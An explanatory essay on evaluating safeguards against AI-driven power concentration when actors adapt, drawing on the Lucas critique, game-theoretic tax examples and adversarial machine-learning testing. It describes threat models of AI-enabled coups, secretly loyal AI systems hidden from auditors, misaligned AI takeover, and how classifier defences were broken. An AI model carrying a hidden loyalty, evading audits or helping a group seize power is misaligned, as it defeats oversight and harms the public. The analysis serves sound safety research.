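# Evaluating safeguards against AI-driven power shifts when actors adapt strategically

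## What the safeguards are for and how actors adapt to them

An AI-driven power shift is a large, lasting transfer of economic, political or military power, made possible by AI, to fewer people or to AI systems themselves. Legislators and researchers have proposed many safeguards, meaning measures to prevent such a shift or keep it small. Most are taxes on AI companies and their products, caps on how much of a resource or capability one actor may hold, or institutional defences such as audits, oversight bodies and limits on who may command what.

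To choose between safeguards, a government needs to estimate how well each would work, which depends on how the people it constrains respond. They may carry on as before or look for a way round the rule, and many of them have the money, lawyers or political office to find one. A company can book its profits in another country, and a head of government can sometimes dismiss the auditor. An evaluation that ignores these responses will usually overrate the safeguard. In economics, the Lucas critique describes a version of this error, and computer-security researchers make it when they test a defence only against attacks designed before the defence existed.

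### How AI could shift power

In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs adapt the sociologist Max Weber's definition of power, under which an actor has power to the extent that it can get the outcomes it wants, even when others resist. Three accounts of how AI could move power away from most people differ mainly in how much anyone has to intend the result.

Gradual disempowerment does not require anyone to seize power. Economies, cultures and states have served people reasonably well partly because they could not run without them. Firms needed workers, and governments needed taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over this work, people lose their wages, and states have less reason to look after citizens whose labour they no longer need. AI systems also come to produce most of what people read and watch. Competition pushes firms and states to hand more decisions to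 AI, because those that hold back fall behind. As people lose influence in one area, their position in the others weakens too.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on this argument, raises an objection that matters for the choice of safeguards. It argues that the convincing versions of the story either rely on misalignment, meaning AI systems that pursue goals their developers and users do not want, or end with power concentrated among humans. People would stop earning wages, but some would still own capital and receive the income from AI. If AI systems somehow earned incomes of their own, humans could tax them at more than 50%. It is also not obvious how the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would lose control if truthful AI advisers were warning them about it. The notes' guess is that the disempowerment of all humans with well-aligned AI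 is about ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe from misalignment.

Defenders of the account answer that people can keep nominal control after losing actual control. For example, British tax officials still collect revenue on behalf of the King, who has very little say in how the government spends it. Defenders also argue that income from capital lasts only as long as a state enforces property rights. People who raise the objection still accept that markets and competition could disempower almost everyone while a small elite stays on top without plotting to, which would already be an AI-driven power shift. If the objection is right, safeguards can target a fairly small number of identifiable people. If it is wrong, they must also deal with thousands of firms making ordinary commercial decisions, none of which looks like an attack.

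An AI-enabled coup, by contrast, needs a plotter. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) starts from the observation that even dictators depend on other people, who can refuse orders. AI that outperforms top human experts in areas such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence could remove that dependence in several ways. A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only the leader. The head of an AI company could have its systems built with a secret loyalty, which they would pass on to the later systems they help design, until some of those end up in the military. Or a handful of people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to out-plan everyone else. The post announcing the report, *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and rosehadshar, 2025), compares such coups with the more familiar threat of AI takeover. Superhuman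 AI seizes power in both cases, but in a takeover the AI is misaligned and keeps that power, while in a coup it goes to the small group that controls the AI.

The value of exclusive access depends on how far ahead the leader is. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, thinks the leading AI company could gain unprecedented power, but observed in June 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had stayed within a few months of one another in capability. The worry is that AI that speeds up AI research could quickly widen that gap.

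Extreme power concentration is the broadest of the three ideas, since it is an outcome that either of the other processes could produce. In Stead and Hobbs's account, AI lets one actor or a small group acquire power, they use it to severely disempower most people, and the arrangement becomes so entrenched that nobody can contest or reverse it. Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration* describes three forces that could lead there. The first is power grabs, including coups. The second is economic, where a company or country becomes rich enough to influence existing institutions or bypass them. The third is interference with people's ability to understand what is going on and organise against it, for example through biased AI advisers or AI-run lobbying. Hadshar thinks the combination is more dangerous than any of them alone, but also lists reasons why extreme concentration may never happen. Competition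 could keep good models in many hands, and people who hold power today will fight to keep it.

Estimates of the likelihood are rough. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (by the pseudonymous nonplus, 2026) puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future at about 23%, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and AI systems reliably do what their controllers intend. The figure combines gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are also gut estimates. The breakdown is probably more useful than the total. Most of the risk involves a head of government, while routes that involve only an AI company's leader add up to about 8%, largely because a company has to get past its own government.

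That last point is about an informal safeguard, and it fits a warning in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) that concentration alone does not establish catastrophe or permanent disempowerment. Anyone who predicts either has to explain why the available correction mechanisms would fail. Anyone who claims that a safeguard would work likewise has to explain why it would succeed.

### What an evaluation of a safeguard measures

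Taxes are the most developed proposals. Ramzanali (2026), in *34 Ways to Tax AI*, lists options ranging from taxes on data-centre electricity to taxes on windfall profits, and says a tax can serve purposes besides raising money, including checking power. Osmonbekov (2026), in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, describes a bill in the US House of Representatives that would tax major AI companies on either the value of their tokens (the small units of data that AI models process) or their revenue from AI services and certain transactions with affiliated companies, whichever raises more tax. The token tax would start at 2% and the revenue tax at 3% while unemployment is at or below 5%, and both would rise with unemployment.

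Evaluations of a tax are usually meant to measure revenue. That is reasonable for a tax intended to pay for jobs, but revenue is a doubtful measure of whether a tax limits power. Hadshar points out that a government that gets most of its money from AI companies loses a self-interested reason to serve its citizens. A tax could therefore meet its revenue target while deepening the government's dependence on AI companies, which was the original concern.

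A cap limits how much of something any one actor may hold. Forethought proposes, for instance, that no single person should direct enough military AI systems to stage a coup. Evaluating a cap means measuring how much each actor holds, and then arguing that holdings below the cap are too small to be dangerous. The second step is easy to skip. A count of the robots under each general's command would show whether the generals comply, but not whether three compliant generals could stage a coup together.

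Institutional defences work by giving somebody the job of noticing or blocking an abuse. Evaluations are meant to measure the chance that they would do so, for example how often auditors find a planted secret loyalty, or whether a court would stop an unlawful order in time. That chance depends heavily on who holds the job. Görgen (2026), in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*, a critical opinion piece, describes a commitment that AI executives and President Trump signed at the White House on September 29, 2026. The commitment recommends internal controls and leaves audits to the companies' own boards, with no public authority to receive reports or impose sanctions. An evaluator could score how well those audits detect faults, but the score would be little help in predicting what happens when the board wants to keep a fault.

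### Static and adaptive evaluation

In a static evaluation, actors keep their old behaviour or follow a fixed script. In an adaptive evaluation, they know about the safeguard and may change their behaviour in response. Many published estimates do not make clear which kind they are. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025. The experts who rated power centralization gave it an 18% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 under business as usual, and an 11% chance with "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to address AI risks. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description of the efforts short, and they acknowledge that experts may have pictured different policies. The description also leaves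 open whether AI companies would fight the policies or work around them. Some experts may have allowed for this and others not, so the seven-point drop is hard to interpret as either a static or an adaptive estimate.

An actor can adapt to a safeguard in several ways. It can adjust within the rule, obeying it and changing its plans accordingly. It can escape the rule's burden lawfully (avoidance) or unlawfully (evasion). It can also weaken, capture or repeal the safeguard (rule-changing). The table gives invented examples.

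| | Tax on AI revenue | Cap on the military AI one person may direct | Outside audit of AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusting within the rule | A company pays, raises its prices and sells less | A commander hands over some systems to an independent colleague | A company repairs the faults that auditors find |
| Avoidance | It books sales through an affiliate outside the tax's reach | The commander hands them to a close ally instead | It moves sensitive work to a unit outside the audit's scope |
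| Evasion | It under-reports its sales | The commander keeps a hidden means of control | It conceals a secret loyalty from the auditors |
| Rule-changing | It lobbies for repeal | A head of government revokes the cap | It persuades legislators to let its own board do the auditing |

Getting actors to adjust within the rule is often a safeguard's whole purpose. If legislators tax AI to slow the replacement of workers, a fall in AI sales is a success, even though it cuts revenue. Avoidance is legal and evasion is illegal, although the conduct may be nearly the same. An evaluator can often find avoidance in company accounts and organisation charts, but people hide evasion, so the number of recorded cases is only a minimum.

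Rule-changing is hard to evaluate because most tests assume the safeguard stays in place. It may also be the most important form of adaptation in this field. Forethought recommends a long list of mitigations but concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of them on the way to seizing power, and Hadshar concedes this too. If nonplus is right that most of the risk involves heads of government, safeguards are often most needed against the people best placed to abolish them.

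### A worked example

We can describe adaptation precisely with two terms from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions that affect one another. An actor's best response is the action that serves it best, given the rules and what the others do. In an equilibrium, every actor is playing a best response to the others, so none gains by changing its action alone.

Take an invented firm with 100 of profit, facing a tax at rate *t*. The firm can shift a share *s* of its profit to a country with no tax. Shifting costs money for lawyers, offices and paperwork, and the cost climbs faster as the share grows: it is *s*²/(2*k*) for each unit of the firm's profit. The number *k* measures how easy shifting is, with a larger *k* meaning cheaper shifting. After tax and shifting costs, the firm keeps

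100 × [1 − *t*(1 − *s*) − *s*²/(2*k*)].

Shifting a little more saves tax at rate *t* and adds cost at rate *s*/*k*. The firm keeps shifting until these are equal, so its best response is *s* = *kt*, up to the point where it has shifted everything. The government then collects 100 × *t*(1 − *kt*). With *k* = 2, the results at several tax rates are as follows.

| Tax rate | Revenue in a static test | Share shifted abroad | Revenue after the best response | Firm's total cost (tax plus shifting) |
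|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 20% | 8 | 9 |
| 25% | 25 | 50% | 12.5 | 18.75 |
| 30% | 30 | 60% | 12 | 21 |
| 40% | 40 | 80% | 8 | 24 |
| 50% | 50 | 100% | 0 | 25 |

In the static test, a 30% tax raises 30, but it raises only 12 once the firm responds. With that response included, revenue peaks at 12.5 with a 25% tax, and a 40% tax raises no more than a 10% tax. The static test therefore gets the ranking wrong as well as the amounts. It ranks the 50% tax highest, although that is the rate in the table that raises nothing once the firm responds.

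The final column shows how much the firm would gain from repeal, though the model does not otherwise cover rule-changing. At a rate of 30%, the tax and the shifting together cost the firm 21, so it would gain from any lobbying campaign that cost less than 21 and was certain to bring repeal. Raising the rate increases the firm's gain from repeal, even where it reduces government revenue.

The government can adapt too, so the result depends on the order of moves. Suppose it can reset the tax rate after the firm has placed its profits. It would then raise the most revenue by taxing whatever the firm left at home at 100%. A firm that foresees this shifts all its profits abroad, so in equilibrium the government collects nothing. The government can collect the 12.5 only if it announces a 25% rate and the firm believes it will keep that rate.

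A static test can fail even when it uses accurate data on past behaviour. Suppose the tax has been 10% for years, and an evaluator has correctly measured that the firm shifts 20% of its profit. Assuming that share stays the same, the evaluator predicts that a 30% tax will raise 30% of 80, or 24. The government would collect only 12, because the firm chose to shift 20% in response to the old rate and would shift more at the new one.

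## The Lucas critique and behaviour that changes with policy

The evaluator who predicted revenue of 24 from a 30% tax wrongly assumed that the firm would behave as it had under the 10% tax. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas argued that the models governments then used to compare economic policies had the same flaw. Economists now call this argument the Lucas critique.

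### Lucas's argument

The models of the time took roughly this form:

*y*(*t*+1) = *F*(*y*(*t*), *x*(*t*), *θ*, *ε*(*t*)).

Here *y*(*t*) describes the economy in period *t* (output, prices, employment), *x*(*t*) is what the government does, and *ε*(*t*) stands for random shocks. *θ* is a list of numbers describing how people respond, such as the share of extra income that households spend. Economists estimated *θ* from past data. To make a static evaluation of a new policy, they put new values of *x* into the equation, kept the old *θ* and calculated the result.

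The trouble lies in where *θ* comes from. Households and firms look ahead when they decide how much to spend, invest and produce, so their decisions depend on what they expect the government to do. Suppose the government follows a rule with settings *λ*, which for a tax might be the rate and the conditions under which it rises. People who know the rule plan around it. The numbers in *θ* therefore depend on *λ*, and the equation should read

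*y*(*t*+1) = *F*(*y*(*t*), *x*(*t*), *θ*(*λ*), *ε*(*t*)).

A change in *λ* now affects both what the government does and how people respond to its actions. The standard method left out the second effect. Lucas concluded that "any change in policy will systematically alter the structure of econometric models".

In the tax example, *λ* is the tax rate *t*, *θ* is the share shifted abroad, and *θ*(*λ*) is *kt*. The evaluator needed to know *k*, a policy-invariant parameter, meaning a number in a model that stays the same when the policy changes. The old data showed that the firm shifted 20% of its profit at a 10% rate, so the evaluator could have calculated that *k* is 2 and predicted the correct revenue of 12.

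A model can forecast well and still have this problem. Lucas accepted that the big models forecast the next few quarters well, but pointed out that forecasters kept re-estimating and adjusting them to fit recent errors. That works while *θ* drifts slowly, but it doesn't show how *θ* will change when the rule changes. Similarly, an evaluator who updated the shifted share every year would forecast revenue very well while the tax stayed at 10%.

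Lucas credited several predecessors with the idea. Goutsmedt, Pinzon-Fuchs and colleagues (2015), in *Criticizing the Lucas Critique*, trace it to the Norwegian economist Ragnar Frisch, who in 1938 criticised Jan Tinbergen's early models of the business cycle. Frisch wanted "autonomous" equations, which keep their form when another part of the system changes, and thought Tinbergen had found only relationships that held while everything else stayed the same. Trygve Haavelmo illustrated the point in 1944 with a car. A driver on a flat, dry road can learn exactly how speed depends on pedal pressure, but that knowledge may become useless once something in the engine changes.

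Jacob Marschak wrote in 1953 that governments must take into account policies that change the structure of the economy, but Goutsmedt and colleagues note that he expected few policies to do so. Lucas thought nearly every change in policy rules would. Much of the later debate is about who was closer to the truth.

### Inflation and output

The most famous application is to the Phillips curve, the tendency of unemployment to be low when inflation is high. Many economists had treated it as a menu from which a government could choose. Lucas used a version with output in place of unemployment, in which sellers see the price of their own product but not the general price level. When a seller's price rises unexpectedly, there may be more demand for that product, which is a reason to produce more. Or all prices may be rising, which is not. Unable to tell, the seller attributes a share *w* of the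 surprise to its own product. For the whole economy,

output above trend = *w* × *β* × (inflation − expected inflation),

where *β* measures how strongly sellers respond to a real improvement in their own price. The share *w* equals *τ*²/(*τ*² + *σ*²). Here *τ*² is the variance of individual prices around the general level, and *σ*² is the variance of the general level around what people expected.

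In an invented example, *β* is 1 and the two variances are equal, so *w* is 0.5. Inflation has averaged 2% for decades, and sellers expect 2%. In years when inflation is 4%, output is 1% above trend, and when inflation is zero, output is 1% below. An economist who fits a line to these data finds that each extra point of inflation comes with an extra half point of output.

The government now raises inflation to 6% permanently, hoping to keep output 2% above trend. This works as long as sellers expect 2%. Once they expect 6%, there is no surprise, and output returns to trend while inflation stays at 6%. If the new policy is also more erratic, so that *σ*² becomes three times *τ*², then *w* falls to 0.25 and any surprise raises output by half as much as before. The fitted line described the old data well, but its position and slope both depended on the old policy.

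American inflation reached 12% in late 1974 and unemployment reached 9% in 1975, a combination inconsistent with the old Phillips curve. The episode strengthened the critique's reputation, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because oil and food prices had also jumped. Goutsmedt and colleagues report that economists who built or defended the older models, including Lawrence Klein and Alan Blinder, doubted that changed expectations explained the stagflation of the 1970s.

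### A tax credit that firms expect to end

Another of Lucas's examples, the investment tax credit, is closer to the safeguards in this field. Under such a credit, the government refunds part of the price of new machinery. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated how much these credits raise investment, assuming that firms regard every tax change as permanent. But a government that uses a credit to fight a recession wants firms to bring purchases forward, which they will do only if they expect the credit to end.

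A permanent 10% credit simply makes machines 10% cheaper. A temporary one also rewards good timing, because a firm that buys now pays 90 for a machine that will cost 100 next year. Let *p* be the chance that a credit in force this year continues next year, and *q* the chance that the government introduces one next year if there is none now. In Lucas's model, switching the credit on raises the amount of machinery firms want in proportion to

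1 + *r* + (*q* − *p*)(1 − *δ*),

where *r* is the yearly cost of capital and *δ* is the share of a machine's value lost to wear each year. With Hall and Jorgenson's values of 0.14 and 0.15, the effect depends heavily on what firms expect.

| What firms expect of the credit | *p* | *q* | Value of the expression | Effect relative to a permanent credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rarely introduced, then permanent | 1 | 0 | 0.29 | 1 |
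| Lasts one year, absent for five years on average | 0 | 0.2 | 1.31 | 4.5 |
| Lasts one year, soon returns | 0 | 1 | 1.99 | About 7 |

These ratios are based on the assumption that firms adjust fully within a year. Lucas thought slower adjustment would probably make them smaller, but the standard estimate could still be several times too low. So the critique also applies when adaptation strengthens a policy. Here adaptation makes the policy much stronger, and a static test underestimates the policy's effect.

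By the same reasoning, a tax on AI companies can have very different effects at the same rate. A company that expects repeal next year may delay taking its profits until then, while one that expects the tax to last may move its operations. To predict which will happen, an evaluator has to know what companies believe about the tax's future. Lucas doubted that anyone could work this out for the American credit of 1962, because it was so new that nobody could tell what rule firms thought the government was following. Most proposed safeguards against AI-driven power shifts would be new in the same way.

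### When the critique applies

The critique matters in practice only under three conditions, each of which can fail: past behaviour was a response to the old policy, people notice and believe the new one, and their response is large enough to change the result.

Past behaviour may have depended little on policy. Hendry (2000), in *Forecast Failure, Expectations Formation, and the Lucas Critique*, argues that sensible people in an economy prone to sudden breaks will use simple forecasting rules that cope well with surprises. For instance, a household might assume that prices will rise next year as fast as they did this year. Its forecasts change when policy changes, but its forecasting rule does not, so *θ* can stay the same. Similarly, Marcellino and Salmon (2002), in *Robust Decision Theory and the Lucas Critique*, argue that firms may prefer a plan that works tolerably under many policies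 to one that is ideal under a single policy. Such behaviour is plausible for a household or a corner shop, but less so for a company with a large tax department, which can rework its plans whenever the law changes. To test this, an evaluator can compare how similar companies behaved in places or years with different rules.

People may also fail to notice a new policy, or not believe it. Lucas's consumption example shows how much this matters. Suppose a household's income rises permanently by 100 a year, and it spends 90% of any income it regards as lasting. If it knows the rise is permanent, it spends 90 more at once. If it mistakes the rise for an ordinary fluctuation, it increases its spending gradually, by about 30 in the first year. That figure rests on two plausible assumptions, that the discount factor is 0.95 and that the household gives the latest year 30% of the weight when it judges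 its lasting income. An equation fitted to past data would predict an increase of 30, which is right only if the household has not understood the policy.

Lucas thought a government could not keep the old estimates accurate by changing policy quietly, because people would gradually work out what had changed, at a pace nobody could predict. He thought it better to announce a rule and stick to it, so that the public and the forecaster were at least thinking about the same policy. But people may not believe the announcement, especially if the government would later gain by breaking its word.

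That leaves the size of the response, which is mostly an empirical matter, and economists have spent decades arguing about it.

### The search for instability

Ericsson and Irons (1995), in *The Lucas Critique in Practice*, collected all the articles in the Social Science Citation Index that cited Lucas's paper and found "virtually no evidence" that supported the critique empirically. Many tests of the critique looked for a date when the government's rule had changed and checked whether private behaviour had changed too. Farmer (2002), in *Why Does Data Reject the Lucas Critique?*, describes one such test, in which Carlo Favero and David Hendry found a break in the process that governed Britain's money supply, but the same equation fitted the public's demand for money throughout.

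Rudebusch (2002), in *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models*, examined how large a change researchers should have expected to find in these studies. Rudebusch simulated an American economy in which people look ahead, so that the critique is true by construction. The simulated Federal Reserve, the US central bank, followed one interest-rate rule for 120 quarters and another for the next 120. The two rules came from published estimates of how the Fed's real behaviour had changed around 1980. Rudebusch then fitted a simple model without expectations, tested whether its coefficients had shifted, and repeated this 5,000 times for each combination of rules and economy.

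The test detected the change in at most 16% of samples, with a median of 6%. It would have raised a false alarm in about 5% even if nothing had changed. The coefficients also moved very little, so the low detection rate was not just due to a weak test. The critique was correct in this setting but made little difference. This result depended on how sensitive the economy was to interest rates. When Rudebusch roughly doubled that sensitivity, the detection rate reached 45% in one case.

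Defenders of the critique replied that the tests were poor. Lindé (2001), in *Testing for the Lucas Critique*, found in simulations that the kind of test Favero and Hendry used cannot detect the critique's effects in small samples. Lubik and Surico (2006), in *The Lucas Critique and the Stability of Empirical Models*, pointed out that the standard tests assume the variance of a model's random errors stays the same, when a change of policy alters it along with the model's coefficients. Correcting for this in their simulations raised the chance of detecting a shift in the inflation equation from 9% to 45%. With American data, the corrected tests found breaks in the early 1980s that the standard test had missed, in the equations for both output and inflation.

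Part of this disagreement is about how big the policy change was. On some estimates, the Fed of the 1960s and 1970s raised interest rates by less than inflation rose, which in these models lets expectations of inflation become self-fulfilling. Rudebusch adjusted the estimated response upwards because the simulations needed a stable economy. Lubik and Surico kept the weak response, and so had a larger change to detect. When they tried a milder change, their corrected test found the shift in the inflation equation only 23% of the time.

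A simulation by Hendry, who thinks the critique largely irrelevant, gives a reason for caution about the negative results. Almost every coefficient in a small model changed sign halfway through, and the test detected this less than a quarter of the time. Hendry concludes that when models visibly fail, the cause is usually a shift in the average level of something, such as growth, rather than a change in how people react. That may be right, but a test that misses such a large change cannot show that reactions have stayed the same. Farmer offers another way to reconcile the evidence with forward-looking behaviour. In some economies, many sets of expectations would each prove correct, so people with accurate expectations need not change their behaviour when the rule changes.

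On balance, the critique seems to matter less for ordinary monetary policy than its reputation suggests. This is only mildly reassuring about safeguards, because the studies mostly concern a central bank adjusting its response to inflation and output, which millions of people barely notice. Rudebusch warns that a model that survived past policy changes may not suit policies outside historical experience. A first tax on AI tokens and a first cap on the military AI one person may direct would both be outside that experience, and both would fall on a few actors with good lawyers and a lot at stake. Their response could still be small, but evaluators cannot assume so from the monetary studies.

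### Whether deep parameters stay fixed

Many economists responded to Lucas by rebuilding their models around "deep" parameters, which describe people's tastes and the available technology. A household's patience, for example, should not depend on the tax code. If these parameters do not change with policy, an economist can estimate them under one policy and calculate how people would behave under another.

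Models meant to answer the Lucas critique have a mixed record. *Are Deep Parameters Stable?* (Estrella and Fuhrer, 2003) tested several models used for monetary policy and found that some forward-looking ones may be less stable than simpler, backward-looking models that also fit the data better. Rudebusch lists two more studies that rejected stability in models designed to answer Lucas. A model can fail such a test because it described tastes or technology badly, even if neither changed. Either way, an evaluator cannot assume that a parameter will stay the same when policy changes just because a modeller calls it deep.

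The *k* in the tax example could change with the tax rate. A 30% tax creates more demand for tax lawyers and accountants than a 10% tax does, and they may get better at shifting profits. If *k* rises from 2 to 2.5, the firm shifts 75% of its profit and the government collects 7.5 instead of the 12 that a careful evaluator would have predicted. Researchers can also simulate people who relearn how to behave under each policy. The AI Economist, a paper that simulates tax policy, claims to escape the critique this way. Researchers still have to make assumptions about what the simulated people want and which options they have.

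### Related ideas

Several other ideas are about rules, measures or predictions that stop working once people respond to them. They overlap with the Lucas critique but are not the same.

Goodhart's law, which the British economist Charles Goodhart formulated in 1975, concerns statistical regularities that break down when they are used for control. Suppose the number of chips an AI company owns has been a good guide to how capable its models are. If a regulator caps that number, companies have a reason to get more capability out of each chip, and the number becomes a worse guide. The Lucas critique applies even without such an indicator. In the tax-credit example, firms bought machines earlier because it was cheaper, and nobody was using their purchases as a measure.

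Campbell's law, from the American psychologist Donald Campbell, is that the more an indicator counts in decisions, the more people will tamper with it and distort the activity it was supposed to track. His example was a school programme in Texarkana that paid teaching contractors according to pupils' test scores. The contractors taught the answers to questions on the test, so the scores became misleading and the teaching got worse.

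In performative prediction, a term that Juan Perdomo and colleagues introduced in 2020, the prediction itself changes what happens. An ordinary machine-learning model with settings *φ* aims for a small average error on data from a fixed distribution *D*. If using the model changes the data, the distribution becomes *D*(*φ*), and the quantity to minimise is

E[*ℓ*(*z*; *φ*)], with *z* drawn from *D*(*φ*),

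where *ℓ* is the error on a case *z*. For example, a bank that predicts a borrower will default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The borrower need not know about the prediction or try to influence it.

Strategic classification, which Moritz Hardt and colleagues set out in 2016, is about people who do try. Someone with features *x* faces a known classifier *f* and can change those features to *x*′ at a cost *c*(*x*, *x*′). The best response is to choose the *x*′ that maximises

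*f*(*x*′) − *c*(*x*, *x*′).

An AI company that wants a "low risk" label from an auditor would change whichever features are easiest to change, whether or not that made its systems safer. The designer of the classifier that assigns the label can anticipate this by, for example, demanding a higher score or relying on features that are hard to fake. Perdomo and colleagues treat this problem, known as strategic classification, as a special case of performative prediction.

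### Actors who can change the rule

People in Lucas's examples can learn the policy rule and plan around it, but they cannot alter it. Marcellino and Salmon set out the critique in three equations. The private sector responds with strength *γ* to the policy it expects next period, and each period's policy is *λ* times the last one, plus a random shock. An economist who relates behaviour to current policy will therefore estimate *θ* = *γλ*, which changes whenever the government changes *λ*. Marcellino and Salmon object that this account is incomplete, because *λ* changes for no stated reason and the private sector only reacts. They think a consistent theory would treat the government and the private sector as players in a game, so that private actors' plans would already allow for the ways in which policy might change.

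They also point out that if the private sector consists of many small actors, each may reasonably treat policy as outside its control. That fits a household deciding how much to save, but not an AI company that supplies much of a government's revenue, or a head of government whose own command over military AI is capped. Such actors can partly choose *λ*, so an evaluator could know *γ* exactly and still get the prediction wrong.

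In the tax example, repealing the 30% rate would be worth 21 to the firm. If a lobbying campaign would cost 5 and have an even chance of success, the firm can expect to save 10.5, so the campaign is worth paying for. Expected revenue then falls from 12 to 6, although *k* has not changed.

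## How machine-learning security tests defences against adaptive attackers

Economists who accept the Lucas critique try to predict how people will respond to a new policy. Researchers in machine-learning security usually look instead for the most damaging response an opponent could make. They test defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed against a particular defence by someone who knows how it works. The field adopted this standard slowly, after researchers had broken dozens of defences that had looked strong in their designers' own tests.

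### Assuming the attacker knows the defence

The standard comes from cryptography. In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. The American mathematician Claude Shannon later shortened this principle to "the enemy knows the system". The design of anything in wide use tends to leak, and an army can quickly replace a lost key but not a whole cipher.

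*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing machine-learning defences, gives the same rule. A defender may keep something secret only if it is easy to replace and an attacker cannot work it out by querying the system. A defence's design rarely meets either condition.

An attacker's knowledge of the design is one part of a threat model, which describes the attacker's goals, knowledge, permitted actions and resources. For a program that labels pictures, the threat model might be that the attacker wants the program to give any wrong label, can inspect the whole program, and may change each pixel by at most 3% of its range. Researchers call an attacker with full access to a system's internals "white-box", and one who can only send inputs and observe outputs "black-box".

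Nobody can properly test whether a defence works without a threat model, because an attacker with no restrictions can defeat any defence, for instance by tampering with the computer that runs it. The threat model also restricts critics. If the designers claim protection against changes of up to 3%, a critic who succeeds with changes of 10% has learned something useful about the defence but has not refuted the claim.

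### Average success and worst-case success

Let *s*(*a*, *d*) be the share of trials in which attack *a* defeats defence *d*. A static test takes a list of *n* attacks, usually ones that people devised before the defence existed, and averages their success:

static score = [*s*(*a*₁, *d*) + … + *s*(*a*ₙ, *d*)] / *n*.

In an adaptive test, the evaluator searches for the most successful attack in *A*(*B*), the set of attacks that the threat model allows within a budget *B*. The budget may limit money, computing time or the number of attempts.

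vulnerability = max *s*(*a*, *d*), over all *a* in *A*(*B*).

If a filter always stops 99 of 100 known attacks and never stops the other one, its static score, the share of those attacks that succeed, is 1%. An attacker who discovers which attack works will use only that one and succeed every time, so the filter's vulnerability is 100%. If the designers then block that attack too, the static score falls to zero, but the attacker may still be able to write one that isn't on the list.

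With pictures, the attacker can choose a different change for each image. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, therefore define the quantity of interest as

*L* = E[max *ℓ*(*f*(*x*′), *y*)], over all *x*′ within distance *r* of *x*.

Here *x* is an ordinary image with correct label *y*, *f* is the classifier (the program that assigns the labels), *ℓ* measures its error, and *r* is the largest change the threat model allows. Because the maximum is inside the average, testers should combine the results of different attacks image by image. Suppose two attacks each fool the classifier on a different half of the images. Either attack alone leaves it 50% accurate, but an attacker who picks the right one for each image reduces its accuracy to zero.

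No tester can try every possible attack. If *T* is the finite set of attacks that a tester does try, then

average success over *T* ≤ highest success in *T* ≤ highest success in *A*(*B*).

Every finite test, static or adaptive, therefore gives only a lower bound on vulnerability. The error always makes the defence look safer than it is, and adding more weak attacks does not reduce it, whereas random errors in an opinion poll fall on both sides of the truth and shrink as the sample grows. (Chance and grading mistakes can separately push a measured score too high.) Uesato and colleagues call the gap between true and measured risk "obscurity". A tester cannot tell from a low measured score alone whether the defence is strong or the attacks were weak.

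Random testing is poor at finding rare failures that an adversary would search for deliberately. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion cases. A million random tests would have slightly less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault.

Testing an attack gives a lower bound on how often attacks can succeed, and a mathematical proof gives an upper bound. If researchers prove that permitted changes can fool a classifier on at most 60% of a set of images, and their best attack fools it on 40%, the true figure is between 40% and 60%. Such proofs are hard to obtain for large systems, and they cover only the images and kinds of change that the researchers analysed.

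### Re-testing the defences of image classifiers

Researchers learned most of this from image classifiers. By 2013 they had found that changes to an image too small for a person to notice could make an accurate classifier mislabel it. They call these altered images adversarial examples. Many teams proposed defences, and other teams kept breaking them.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) re-tested nine defences accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The designers of all nine had argued, without proof, that the defences would withstand white-box attackers. Attacks within the designers' own threat models defeated six of the defences completely and one partly.

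The original tests used standard attacks, which searched for adversarial examples in small steps guided by the classifier's gradient, a calculation of how its output responds to small changes in the image. Seven of the nine defences made this calculation useless, some on purpose and some by accident. The standard attacks then got stuck, and the defences' high scores misled their designers, because other search methods could still find adversarial examples. The designers of one defence, which resized and padded images at random, had considered a stronger attack but dismissed it as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues found a practical way to attack across all the random variations, and accuracy fell from 32.8% to zero.

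Readers can check for signs of some of these failures. An attacker allowed to change an image without limit can replace it with a picture of something else, so such attacks should always succeed. If they do not, they are missing adversarial examples that certainly exist. White-box attacks should also do at least as well as black-box attacks, because a white-box attacker has strictly more information.

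Designers responded by testing their defences against adaptive attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report that the share of new defences tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They examined 13 recent defences, almost all of which had been tested this way, and circumvented every one. For most of them, accuracy under attack fell to that of an undefended classifier.

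Many designers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without working out how to adapt it to their own. Others had set their attack a goal that did not quite match success, so even a perfect search could have failed. One team had a simple defence and designed a sensible attack against the whole system, but part of the attack was aimed at fooling components that a real attacker could ignore. A better-aimed attack cut accuracy from 55% to 37%. Tramèr and colleagues needed only well-known tools throughout, so they blamed the way people designed the tests, not a lack of technology.

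The table gives examples from the three re-testing papers. The images and the permitted changes differ, so the rows do not rank the defences.

| Defence | Accuracy under attack in earlier tests | Accuracy in the re-test | Re-tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 30% | Athalye and colleagues |
| PixelDefend | 75% | Below 10% | Uesato and colleagues |
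| High-level guided denoiser | 75% | 0% | Uesato and colleagues |
| k-winners-take-all with adversarial training | 50% | 0.16% | Tramèr and colleagues |
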